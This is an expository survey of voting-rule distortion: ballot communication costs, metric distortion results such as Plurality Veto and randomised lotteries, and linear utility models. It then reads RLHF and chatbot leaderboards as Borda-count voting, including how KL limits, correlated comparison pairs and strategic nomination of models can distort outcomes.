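In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues compare all possible types of ballot by the number of bits needed to send one. With m = 100 alternatives, naming a favourite takes 6.6 bits, a threshold approval vote 100 and a complete ranking 525. The ranking is the longest, but it cannot guarantee a distortion below order √m. In one of their rules, each voter places every alternative in one of about log m bands of utility. This achieves constant distortion and, for large m, takes fewer bits than a ranking.

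Mandal, Shah and Woodruff showed in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* that, when all voters answer the same question, about m/d bits per voter are necessary and sufficient for distortion d if the organiser fixes the question in advance, and about m/d³ if the organiser draws it at random. Both results hold up to logarithmic factors. For m = 100 and d = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, a fixed question takes 25 bits per voter and a random one takes 1.6.

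The first figure is slightly more than it takes to name four favourites, and the second is less than it takes to name one. Neither is a usable estimate. The randomised rule's bound includes a factor of log³ m, which is about 293 here and raises 1.6 bits to about 460, before constants. The proof also guarantees only that distortion is at most 12d, or 48. The formulas do show that random questions shorten the ballot by a factor of about d² when m is large.

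In the randomised rule, all voters compress their utilities with the same random formula and send the short result to the organiser. The organiser adds these summaries to get a summary of everybody's combined utilities, then uses it to draw several alternatives, each with probability proportional to the square of its welfare, and picks the one with the highest estimated welfare. Squaring makes the best alternative more likely to be drawn.

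Software agents could do this easily, but no human voter could do it by hand. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues themselves warn that, with human voters, it is crucial to understand how the number of bits relates to mental effort and whether people can follow the rule.

### Can people answer these questions?

Amanatidis and colleagues partly answer the objection that asking voters for numbers defeats the purpose of using rankings. Their guarantees still hold, in a weaker form, if every stated utility is within a constant factor of the truth. For example, if answers may be too high or too low by a factor of 2, the guarantee of the simplest rule gets worse by a factor of at most 4. This doesn't cover a voter who politely gives five points to a worthless option, because that answer is wrong by an infinite factor.

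Voters can also gain influence by exaggerating. Rules that work without normalisation use each number as given, so a voter who multiplies all their answers by ten gets ten times the influence. Asking each voter to divide a fixed number of points among the options prevents this, but then the voter has to think about all the options at once.

Questions about ratios are easier to answer. Amanatidis and colleagues also consider comparison queries, which ask, for example, whether one alternative is at least three times as good as another. About log² m of these queries per voter are enough for constant distortion under unit-sum utilities. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023) argues similarly for thresholds relative to the voter's top choice, since voters then only need to compare options instead of coming up with absolute numbers.

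*Rank, Pack, or Approve* examines real voters' effort using data from Stanford's online platform, which has hosted more than 150 budgeting processes with approval, ranking and knapsack ballots. Voters spent more time on ballots with more projects or more choices to make, but they were no more likely to give up. This is encouraging for longer ballots, although it is a correlation, and time spent does not show whether the answers are accurate.

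The ballot format also affects what people choose. Ballots that make voters deal with costs lead to cheaper projects, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Direct Democracy and the Stanford Participatory Budgeting Platform*. Voters may still be consistent, since anyone working within a budget has a reason to pick cheap projects. But if the format also changes how people value the projects, there are no fixed utilities for a distortion bound to describe.

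### Feedback forms for language models

These results bear on AI training only indirectly. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* notes that RLHF asks each person for far fewer comparisons than a full ranking would need. When a voter's cost for an alternative is modeled as a distance, t comparisons per voter among m alternatives cannot guarantee a distortion below order m/t. One comparison per person also limits what a developer can learn about which preferences tend to occur together, a problem that also arises in Nash learning.

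Strength of preference is the clearest case for asking voters for more than a ranking. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) studies elections in which voters also report roughly how many times closer one alternative is than the other. With two alternatives and no such reports, the lowest distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee is 3. If each voter also reports whether the ratio is above 2.4, the paper's formula gives 1.83. A "much better" button could collect this information if annotators agree on what "much" means.

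A rating scale resembles a ballot with several thresholds. On the ballots that Latifian and colleagues study, voters never say which of two candidates on the same level they prefer, and distortion can still be low. Allowing ties between responses therefore needn't do much harm if annotators also rate how good the tied responses are. Without a rating, a tie could mean that both responses are excellent or that both are useless. Star ratings also differ from these ballots, because the ballots' thresholds are fixed shares of a voter's total utility for all the candidates, whereas an annotator who gives a response four stars has usually seen only a few of the possible responses.

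## Voters and options placed in a common space

Asking voters for more than a ranking can reduce distortion, and so can assuming that their preferences have some structure. In the metric model, voters and alternatives are points in a common space, and the distance between a voter and an alternative measures how bad the alternative is for the voter. Voters rank the alternatives from nearest to farthest. The space could be a map when a town is deciding where to build a library, or a range of political positions when it is electing a mayor.

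The voting rule uses only the rankings and is meant to choose an option with a low average distance from the voters. Metric distortion is the voters' average distance to the outcome divided by their average distance to the best alternative, in the worst case over all placements of voters and options consistent with the ballots. All voters' distances are on a common scale, so the model needs no normalisation.

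### Why losses can stop growing with m

Distances satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Let o be the best alternative and w the winner, at distance 1 from each other. A voter who prefers w to o is at least 1/2 away from o, because the voter's distances to o and w add up to at least 1 and the distance to o is no shorter than the distance to w. Any other voter is at most 1 farther from w than from o.

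If a share s of the voters prefers w to o, then o costs at least s/2 on average, and w costs at most 1 − s more than o. The ratio of their costs is therefore at most

1 + (1 − s)/(s/2) = 2/s − 1

A Condorcet winner has s ≥ 1/2 against every rival, so its distortion is at most 3, however many alternatives there are. A plurality winner is ranked first by at least 1/m of the voters, so its distortion is at most 2m − 1. With 100 alternatives, this bound is 199, compared with 10,000 under unit-sum utilities. Copeland's rule, whose unit-sum distortion is unbounded, has a metric distortion of 5.

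In the worst cases for plurality under unit-sum utilities, the winner's supporters hardly cared who won. In the metric model, a voter who is indifferent between the best option o and the winner w must be at least half as far from each as they are from each other. Such voters add to the total distance of even the best option, which limits how many times larger the winner's total can be.

### Two voters and two alternatives

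Suppose there are two voters, one who prefers a to b and one who prefers b to a. Options a and b are at distance 1, and the rule elects b. In the worst case, the first voter is at a and the second is halfway between a and b. The voters' average distance is then 1/4 to a and 3/4 to b, three times as much. If the rule elects a instead, the same worst case occurs with the roles reversed, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3.

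*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) uses this election to show why lotteries help. A fair coin toss has an expected cost of 1/2 in both placements, which is only twice the lowest cost. A lottery that favours one alternative does worse when the other is better, so no rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.

### Plurality Veto

With three or more alternatives, there may be no Condorcet winner. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can still achieve a distortion of 3, but their rule was complicated. Two years later, Kizilkaya and Kempe found a much simpler one, which they describe in *Plurality Veto* (2022):

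1. Give each alternative one point for every voter who ranks it first.
2. Let the voters take turns. Each voter removes one point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points.
3. Elect the alternative that loses the last point.

The table shows an example with five voters.

| Turn | Ranking | Removes a point from | Points left for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2, 1, 2 |
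| Voter 1 | a, b, c | c | 2, 1, 1 |
| Voter 2 | a, b, c | c | 2, 1, 0 |
| Voter 3 | b, c, a | a | 1, 1, 0 |
| Voter 4 | c, b, a | a | 0, 1, 0 |
| Voter 5 | c, b, a | b | 0, 0, 0 |

The winner is b. To see why its distortion is at most 3, pair each voter with the owner of the point they removed. Voter 1 removed a point that c got from voter 4. At that moment b still had a point, so voter 1 likes b at least as much as c. One route from voter 1 to c goes through the best alternative o and then through voter 4, so

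dist(1, b) ≤ dist(1, c) ≤ dist(1, o) + dist(o, 4) + dist(4, c) ≤ dist(1, o) + 2 × dist(4, o)

The last step holds because c is voter 4's favourite, so voter 4 is no farther from c than from o. The same argument works for every pair. Each voter has exactly one point, so adding the five inequalities shows that b's total cost is at most three times o's.

Under plurality, a and c would tie on these ballots, and a's total distance from the voters could be four times b's. This happens if b, c and voters 3 to 5 are all at the same point, and voters 1 and 2 are halfway between that point and a.

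The winner under Plurality Veto can depend on the order in which voters take turns. If voters 3, 4 and 5 take the first three turns, c wins. The distortion guarantee of 3 still holds, but voters may reasonably object to the order affecting the result. Kizilkaya and Kempe developed a version in which all voters remove points simultaneously, and *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) shows that its distortion is also 3.

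Vetoes can also protect minorities, but stronger protection can increase distortion. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, study a family of rules in which a higher k gives small groups more power to block alternatives they dislike. The distortion is 3 for k = 1 and rises by 2 each time k increases by 1, up to 2m − 1. If distortion is instead measured by the largest distance from any voter to the winner, it is 3 for every k, which is the best possible.

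Sometimes a group needs a full ranking, for example so that an employer can make further offers if the first candidate declines. Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026), in *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, fill the places one at a time with a weighted version of Plurality Veto and still achieve a distortion of 3. This requires knowing how much each voter cares about each place. If voters' weights differ and are unknown, distortion is unbounded, and normalising the weights only reduces it to order m.

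### Lotteries below 3

With n voters, electing a random voter's favourite has a distortion of 3 − 2/n, which is close to 3 in a large electorate. A maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average in pairwise majority comparisons, has a distortion of 3. The first large improvement came in 2024, with a mixture of maximal lotteries and another rule that has a distortion of at most 2.753. The other rule does well on the placements that are worst for maximal lotteries. In 2026 Fabian Frank and Qilin Ye independently proved a bound of 2.5 for an even mixture of a maximal lottery and a randomised relative of Plurality Veto. Shah then reduced the bound to 2.1441. No rule can achieve a distortion below 2.1126.

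Shah's rule uses a random-size stable lottery, which is related to the stable lotteries over committees. Its definition involves picking a voter at random, picking a random whole number D, and then making D independent draws from the lottery. For every alternative c, the probability that the voter prefers c to all the draws must be at most the average of 1/(D + 1). If D is always 1, this is a maximal lottery. The copying argument for stable lotteries also shows that a random-size stable lottery always exists. To choose the winner, the organiser draws from the lottery only once, whatever the value of D.

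To see why a random D helps, suppose that everything the lottery might pick is at distance 1 from the best alternative o.

- If D is always 1, half of the voters may rank o above everything in the lottery and the other half may rank it below everything. The first half could be exactly at o and the second half at distance 1/2 from o and from everything in the lottery. Then o costs 1/4 on average and the lottery costs 3/4, so the ratio is 3.
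- If D is always 10, at most 1/11 of the voters can rank o above everything. But a voter who ranks o above 77% of the lottery, measured by probability, prefers it to all ten draws only 7% of the time. The condition therefore allows almost everyone to rank o that high, and the worst ratio is 2.58.
- If D is 1 or 10 with equal probability, the condition limits both kinds of voter, and the worst ratio is 2.17.

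These figures apply only to elections of this shape. Shah used a computer search to find a distribution that works well for all elections. In the resulting rule, D is 1, 2, 9 or 10.

Shah guided GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to all the proofs and verified them himself. Cai and colleagues, whose bound of 2.1248 is lower, also credit GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis. A voter who ranks c above a share t of the lottery prefers c to all k draws from it with probability t^k, so Shah's condition concerns an average of such powers. Cai and colleagues allow other increasing functions of t. Their lower bound needs this wider family, because Shah proved that no choice of D can bring the distortion down to 2.136. A computer-checked proof shows that the lowest distortion the wider family can guarantee is about 2.1247, only 0.012 above the lower bound for all rules.

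A lottery with a low expected total distance from voters can still pick a poor alternative. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) shows that any alternative a maximal lottery might pick has a total distance from voters at most 8.13 times that of the best alternative. The paper also shows that drawing uniformly at random from a list of fixed length can achieve a distortion below 3, however many alternatives are on the ballot. Short lists are easier to explain and check, and they leave less room for alternatives that most voters find unacceptable.

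Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proved that a lottery over two alternatives, with suitable probabilities, can always achieve a distortion below 3. But the improvement their proof guarantees is extremely small. One would have to take the logarithm of its reciprocal more than 4,000 times in a row to get down to 1. They proved a more useful bound for elections in which half of the voters have the same favourite. Electing that favourite with probability 2/3, and otherwise an alternative chosen by a veto procedure, has a distortion of at most 7/3. In general, no lottery over two alternatives can guarantee less than 7/3.

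### What the triangle inequality rules out

Suppose one resident loves both the opera and the football stadium, and so is at distance zero from each. The opera and the stadium must then be at the same point, so every football fan must love opera too. More generally, if one voter is close to both x and y, nobody can be close to x and far from y, a condition that many ordinary tastes violate.

Even on a real map, distance may not measure inconvenience. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* points out that people may care whether a facility is on their way to work, and that their inconvenience may rise faster than the distance. If inconvenience is the square of the distance, the placement in the two-voter example makes the wrong choice five times as inconvenient as the right one, instead of three times. In politics, voters may trust one candidate more than another with the same positions.

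Rankings alone cannot show that the metric assumption is false. Any set of rankings fits a space in which all distances are between 1 and 2. Such distances always satisfy the triangle inequality because any two of them add up to at least 2. An organiser has to judge from other evidence whether the assumption is reasonable.

Cai and colleagues defend the model by noting that a rule with low distortion must do well in every space consistent with the ballots. They take this as a sign that the rule doesn't behave unreasonably, whether or not any particular space describes the voters. This is a fair reason to use the model to look for new rules, but a less convincing reason to trust those rules when the assumption fails, because Plurality Veto can then do very badly.

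### Rules for both models

*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* gives an example of how badly Plurality Veto can perform. There are 1,000 voters, a compromise x and ten other alternatives. Each of the ten is the first choice of 99 voters, who all rank x second, and the last choice of 100 voters. The remaining ten voters rank x first. Plurality Veto never elects an alternative with more last places than first places, so x wins.

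Under unit-sum utilities, if the ten voters who rank x first are indifferent and everybody else cares only about their favourite, x has welfare 0.9 and each other alternative has about 100, so the ratio is 110. With 10,000 voters, of whom still only ten rank x first, the ratio is 1,100. Plurality's ratio can never exceed 121 with 11 alternatives.

Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah fix this with a rule called Pruned Plurality Veto. One version removes every alternative that fewer than n/(7m) voters rank first, then runs Plurality Veto on the rest. In the example, the cut-off is 13 voters, so x is removed. Every remaining alternative has enough first places to limit the unit-sum distortion to 7m², by the same argument as for plurality.

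The metric distortion of this version is at most 10. At least six sevenths of the voters still have their favourite on the list, so the total distance from the voters to the best remaining alternative can't be much more than three times that of the best overall. Plurality Veto then picks an alternative whose total distance is at most 3 times that of the best remaining one. A lower cut-off brings the metric bound closer to 9 but raises the unit-sum bound. No deterministic rule can be optimal in both models, because any deterministic rule with a metric distortion of 3 has a unit-sum distortion of at least order m²√m.

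A lottery avoids most of this conflict. The Truncated Harmonic rule works like this:

1. Find the Plurality Veto winner, w.
2. Draw a voter at random.
3. Give each alternative that this voter prefers to w a small probability, which falls with its position on the ballot as in the harmonic rule.
4. Give the rest of the probability to w, and none to anything the voter ranks below w.

The metric distortion is at most 3 + ε, where a smaller ε means a higher probability for w. The unit-sum distortion is of order √m log m for any fixed ε. The ordinary harmonic rule, like the Stable Lottery Rule, has unbounded metric distortion. Truncation prevents this because a voter's ballot adds no probability to any option the voter ranks below w.

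Both rules need complete rankings. If voters list only their top ten of 100 alternatives, any deterministic rule with bounded unit-sum distortion has a metric distortion of order 91, ignoring constants. A rule designed only for the metric model can achieve order 10. Organisers who use short ballots must therefore decide whether they trust the unit-sum model or the metric model more.

### Alternatives as lists of features

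A language model can give so many different responses to a prompt that a bound of order √m is almost useless. But developers can represent each response as a list of numerical features, and in RLHF they commonly assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, by Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, studies the distortion of voting rules under this assumption.

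In the main model, each alternative has d features, which are non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Each voter has d weights, which are also non-negative and add up to 1. If the features are accuracy, warmth and brevity, a response with features (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 to a voter who cares equally about accuracy and warmth and not at all about brevity. The theorems also assume that some mixture of the alternatives matches each voter's weights, so that nobody finds everything worthless. Unit-sum utilities are the special case in which each alternative has a value of 1 on its own separate feature and 0 on the rest, so that d equals m, the number of alternatives.

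Three proposed rules have bounds that depend only on d. One of them, maximum coordinate plurality, shortlists the alternative with the most of each feature, then elects the plurality winner among these at most d alternatives. Every voter gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d, and the alternative with the most of that feature has at least 1/d of it. Each voter's favourite on the shortlist is therefore worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner is the favourite of at least n/d voters, so its welfare is at least n/d³, and the distortion is at most d³.

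The linear stable lottery rule adapts the Stable Lottery Rule. It uses committees of √d alternatives and replaces the uniform half with a lottery whose average features are as balanced as possible. This lottery gives every voter an expected utility of at least 1/d. Picking uniformly no longer guarantees every voter a minimum utility, because most alternatives may have similar features. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the distortion is at most 2√d.

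Unlike both of these rules, the pure stable lottery rule does not require knowing the features. It draws a committee of 2d alternatives from a stable lottery and picks one member at random. It needs no second half, because the existence of the balanced lottery implies that the best alternative has welfare at least n/d. On average, the committee leaves out fewer than n/(2d) voters, so they account for at most half of that welfare. This gives a distortion of at most 4d.

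| Rule | Needs the features | Bound | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum coordinate plurality | Yes | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Linear stable lottery rule | Yes | 2√d | 20 |
| Pure stable lottery rule | No | 4d | 400 |

These bounds don't depend on the number of responses, whereas the original Stable Lottery Rule's guarantee would be 2,000 with a million responses. No randomised rule can improve on order √d, and no deterministic rule can improve on order d², so a single winner is still a poor choice in the worst case.

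A language model can easily produce many almost identical responses, which is a good reason to prefer bounds in d. Under unit-sum utilities, adding a copy of an alternative changes which utilities are possible, because each voter's utilities must still sum to 1 with the copy included. With linear utilities, the copy has the same features and value as the original, and the values of the other alternatives don't change.

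Some rules are still sensitive to copies of an option. Suppose all voters want only x, and the ballot also contains a million copies of a worthless response. The harmonic rule picks x only about 3.5% of the time, so its distortion is at least 29, even though two features are enough to describe this election. The distortion grows without limit as more copies are added. By contrast, the pure stable lottery rule with d = 2 uses committees of four and limits the average share of voters left out to a quarter. A committee without x leaves out every voter, so x is on the committee at least three quarters of the time, and the distortion is at most 5.3.

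In the linear model, every response's features add up to 1, so no response can be more accurate, warmer and briefer than another unless the features include one that nobody wants. A weighted sum of features also cannot represent someone who likes brevity only when the answer is correct.

Linear utilities fit the metric model if a voter's cost is defined as 1 minus their utility, because these costs satisfy the triangle inequality. Plurality Veto therefore has a distortion of at most 3 on these costs, but this bound guarantees little about welfare. If the best response has an average utility of 0.4 and the winner has 0, their average costs are 0.6 and 1, a ratio of 1.67, while the ratio of their welfare is infinite.

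The researchers also tested their methods on two datasets. One was MovieLens, which has 100,000 ratings of 1,700 films by 1,000 people. They drew elections with 100 voters and 25 films from it. The other was a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. For each set of rankings, they computed the worst-case distortion over all linear utilities consistent with it. As expected, the rules that minimise this distortion for the given ballots did best, and their advantage seemed to grow with d.

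More surprisingly, distortion fell as d rose, although the theoretical lower bounds rise with d. The hardest elections for large d therefore seem to be unlike those in the data. The results show how much information a ranking can leave out if people's utilities are linear, but the experiments do not show that they are. The researchers fitted non-negative, normalised features to the film ratings. For the survey, they derived the features from text embeddings, in which a language model represents each statement as a list of numbers.

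## Borda count in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of the models so far assume that people rank options exactly by utility. RLHF, the standard way to train language models on human choices, instead assumes that people usually choose the better of two responses but make mistakes, more often when the responses are close in value. RLHF also turns everybody's choices into one score per response, which makes it a voting rule. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gave the first systematic account of how much average welfare this rule can lose.

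### The Bradley–Terry model

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model that gives each response x a number r(x), so that the differences between these numbers match people's recorded choices as well as possible. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, while limiting how far it moves from the reference policy, the model before this training.

The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice. A user with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x to y with probability

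σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β describes how reliably choices follow them. A user who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 73% of the time if β = 1 and 99.3% of the time if β = 5. A user who values x only 0.1 more than y chooses x 62% of the time if β = 5. An indifferent user chooses each option half the time.

Different users have different utilities, but the reward model gives each response a single reward. Training picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, as if one person had made them all. Gölz and colleagues call this person a "mythical user". Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but leads to the same policy in their analysis.

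### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

The Borda score of a response is its chance of beating a response drawn at random from the comparison data. If there are plenty of comparisons and every response can have its own reward, the fitted rewards rank responses exactly by Borda score.

The proof uses the fact that raising r(x) slightly makes the data more likely if x has won more often than the current rewards predict, and less likely if x has won less often. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates must therefore agree for every response. The predicted win rate of x is the average of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over its opponents y, which increases with r(x). So a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

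Suppose 60 of 100 users rank three responses x, y, z and the other 40 rank them y, z, x, all without mistakes. x beats each rival with 60% of the votes, so it is the Condorcet winner. But y gets the highest reward because it beats z every time and x 40% of the time, an average of 70% compared with 60% for x. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Borda's tendency to favour consensus may help explain why trained models can feel like "the safe average" even without explicit safety training. Halpern and colleagues mention the old complaint that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

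Choosing y may still be right, since the 60 may like it almost as much as x.

Some developers collect several judgments per pair and keep only the majority's answer. This data-cleaning step changes the voting rule from Borda count to Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head majority wins. Under Copeland's rule, x comes first.

### From win rates to average utility

For a training method, the distortion is

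sup [ best average utility of any allowed policy / average utility of the trained policy ]

A policy is a lottery over responses, and the allowed policies are those within a given distance of the reference policy. The supremum is over all populations of users, all reference policies and all distance limits. The number of comparisons goes to infinity, so there is no sampling error. Without a distance limit, RLHF puts all probability on the Borda winner.

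The main tool is a pair of straight lines that bound the S-shaped curve σ. Let g be the difference u(x) − u(y) for one user.

- If g is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the user's chance of choosing x is at most 1/2 + (β/4)g.
- If g is negative, the curve lies below the straight line between its values at −1 and 0, so the chance is at most 1/2 + sg, where s = σ(β) − 1/2.

Since s is never larger than β/4 and utilities are never negative, the chance is at most 1/2 + (β/4)u(x) − s × u(y) in both cases. This expression is linear, so it survives averaging over users. With U for average utility,

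win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) U(x) − s U(y)

If x wins at least half the time, the left side is not negative, and U(y) is at most F × U(x), where

F = (β/4)/s = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

The factor F measures how far the curve is from a straight line. If the curve were straight, F would be 1 and the majority would always choose the response with the higher average utility. The curve flattens, so someone who cares ten times as much has much less than ten times the effect on the win rate. Suppose β = 5, which gives a bound of 2.53. If 19% of users value x at 1 and y at 0, and the other 81% value x at 0 and y at 0.1, then y wins 50.5% of comparisons, although x has 2.3 times the average utility.

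Borda compares each response with many others, so one application of the bound is not enough. Gölz and colleagues applied it twice and showed that the distortion is at most F². Alipour and Goyal later proved a bound of 2F. Let w be the Borda winner and o the best response. If w beats o head to head, U(o) is at most F × U(w). Otherwise, let R be the average utility of the opponents they face besides each other.

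The Borda winner, w, wins at least half of these other comparisons, so R ≤ F × U(w). The second step compares w and the best response, o, with a hypothetical response that nobody values. Against the same opponents, w's win rate exceeds this worthless response's by at most (β/4)U(w), because the curve is never steeper than β/4. The win rate of o exceeds the worthless response's by at least s(U(o) − R). Since w's win rate is at least as high as o's, U(o) − R ≤ F × U(w). Adding the two inequalities gives U(o) ≤ 2F × U(w).

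The last column of the table gives a lower bound on Borda's worst-case distortion, which comes from a construction by Gölz and colleagues.

| β | F | First Borda bound, F² | Newer Borda bound, 2F | Borda's distortion is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.75 | 3.31 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 8.03 |

The newer bound is better only when F exceeds 2, which happens when β is above about 3.8. If a user picks the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons, as Gölz and colleagues suppose, then β ≈ 4.6 and F ≈ 2.34, so RLHF without a distance limit achieves at least about 21% of the best average utility. Nash learning from human feedback achieves a factor of F, the best that any training method can guarantee from one comparison per user.

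### Noise reverses the classic verdict on voting rules

None of these bounds depends on the number of responses, whereas Borda's distortion was unbounded when voters made no mistakes. Mistakes help because they contain some information about how strongly voters feel. In the earlier election between a camp that cared only about a and one that cared only about d, Borda elected b, which nobody valued, because everybody ranked it second. In the noisy model, voters who care only about a are indifferent between b, c and d and order them at random. So b comes second on only about a third of the ballots, and a and d have the highest Borda scores.

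Rules that depend mainly on first choices benefit much less. Alipour and Goyal study full rankings. Each voter builds a ranking from the top, choosing the next option from those that remain with probability proportional to e^(βu). This gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities for any pair of options.

Suppose β = 5 and there are 101 options. Two percent of voters have utility 1 for option w and 0 for every other option, while the other 98% have utility 0 for w and 1 for each of the other 100 options. The 98% spread their first choices across those 100 options, so w wins under plurality with 1.2% of the vote, against 0.99% for each rival. Yet every rival has 49 times the average utility of w. Borda ranks w last because w wins fewer than 3% of its head-to-head comparisons.

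Electing a randomly drawn voter's favourite fails in a different way. Suppose there are 100 groups of equal size, each with its own favourite worth 1, and everybody values a compromise at 0.5. With β = 5, a random voter names the compromise less than 5% of the time and usually names an option that 99% of people find worthless. The compromise provides 15 times the average utility of this rule.

| Rule | Distortion at most | Distortion at least |
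|---|---|---|
| Borda and Copeland | 2F | about β, for large β |
| Plurality | e^(2β)/β | about half the smaller of e^β and m |
| A random voter's favourite | m × e^β | almost m, for large β |
| Plurality Veto | not known | (β ln m)/6, for a wide range of β |

Plurality Veto is optimal among deterministic rules in the metric model, but random mistakes can put a good option last on many ballots, which raises the rule's distortion. With a million options and β = 10, Plurality Veto's distortion is at least 23, while Borda's is at most 10.

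The common view that plurality is a poor rule fits these results much better than the classic ones. But these results depend on voters making enough mistakes. As β grows, voters make fewer mistakes and the guarantee for Borda worsens without limit, approaching the classic result. A developer who finds more careful annotators therefore gets a weaker guarantee, which is odd for a measure of training quality.

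### Staying close to the reference policy

In practice, RLHF limits how far the trained model can move from the original model. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. If a model goes from an even split between two responses to always giving the first, the probability of the first response doubles, so the distance is ln 2, or about 0.69.

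Gölz and colleagues show that such a limit can make the distortion of RLHF exponential in β. Their example has three responses, a, b and c. Suppose that β = 10 and that one user in 2,200 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0, while everybody else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0.

| Response | Average utility | Win rate against c | Share of the reference policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.035% | one half |
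| b | 0.00045 | 0.050% | one half |
| c | 0.9995 | | almost none |

In direct comparisons, users prefer a to b 73% of the time. But suppose c appears in the comparison data a million times as often as a or b. The rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on their rare wins against c. b beats c more often than a does, and so gets a higher reward, because b's few supporters nearly always choose it over c, while a's supporters like c far more.

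With no distance limit this would be harmless, because RLHF would choose c. But the reference policy almost never produces c, and if the limit is ln 2, training can do little but move probability between a and b. RLHF moves it to b, although a is 220 times better than b. With the share of b's supporters that Gölz and colleagues chose, this ratio is e^β/(10β), which is only about 3 for β = 5 but about 22,000 for β = 15.

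In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that this loss comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, and is not inherent in RLHF. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range. Let B be a bound on the absolute log ratio of a response's probabilities under the comparison data and the reference policy. In a representative case, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible.

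The reply seems convincing for this example, because the example needs an extreme mismatch. If the reference policy produces c once in a trillion responses, RLHF still raises c's probability to about 2.5%, and its policy is only about 2.1 times worse than the best one allowed. The ratio gets close to 220 only when the reference policy's probability of c is around 10^(−100). Such a low probability is normal for one long text, but it would be strange for a whole type of response that dominates the data.

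A developer can keep the mismatch small by sampling the compared responses from the model about to be trained. Reusing comparisons of other models' responses is riskier. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that this makes some loss unavoidable, but that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The way responses are paired can also increase distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for any β, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, so that some pairs appear much more often than others.

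### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous language models and vote for one. Its leaderboard fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, just as RLHF does for responses. The bounds without a distance limit therefore apply to it, with language models in place of responses. If β = 5, another model on the list could in theory be 3.48 times as useful to the average user as the top one, but never more than 5.07 times as useful. Gölz and colleagues worry more about the choice of pairs, because the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Their theorem about correlated pairs means that no bound is then guaranteed, although it doesn't show that the actual rankings are wrong.

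Asking each user for more votes could help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that the site's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. With one vote per user, nobody can recover the average utilities, however many users vote. Many repeated votes from the same user on the same task would reveal that user's utilities up to a constant. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about its structure. They add that response times carry information about how strongly people feel.

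Borda scores also depend on which other models are included, and developers can exploit this. Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, so A is first. B's developer then enters a weak model C, which loses to A 60% of the time and to B 80% of the time. If all pairs are compared equally often, A's average win rate is 57.5% and B's is 62.5%, so B moves into first place without improving.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies this tactic, which it calls strategic nomination, and proposes harmonic weights as a remedy. The method ranks the models by how many others they beat head to head and gives the model in place r a weight of 1/r. In the example, A, B and C get weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Counting votes in proportion to the opponent's weight puts A ahead again, 57% to 54%. The weights also change rankings that nobody has manipulated, and the paper measures by how much.

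Reward models have the same weakness, since near-copies of one response can shift the rewards of all the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate. A group of paraphrases then counts about as much as one response. The weights depend on how developers define closeness.

### When a reward model overrules everybody

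In practice, a reward model computes rewards from features of the text so that it can score new responses, which means it can't set each response's reward independently. As a result, it can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement that if everybody prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get a higher reward. The plain Borda count always satisfies this requirement.

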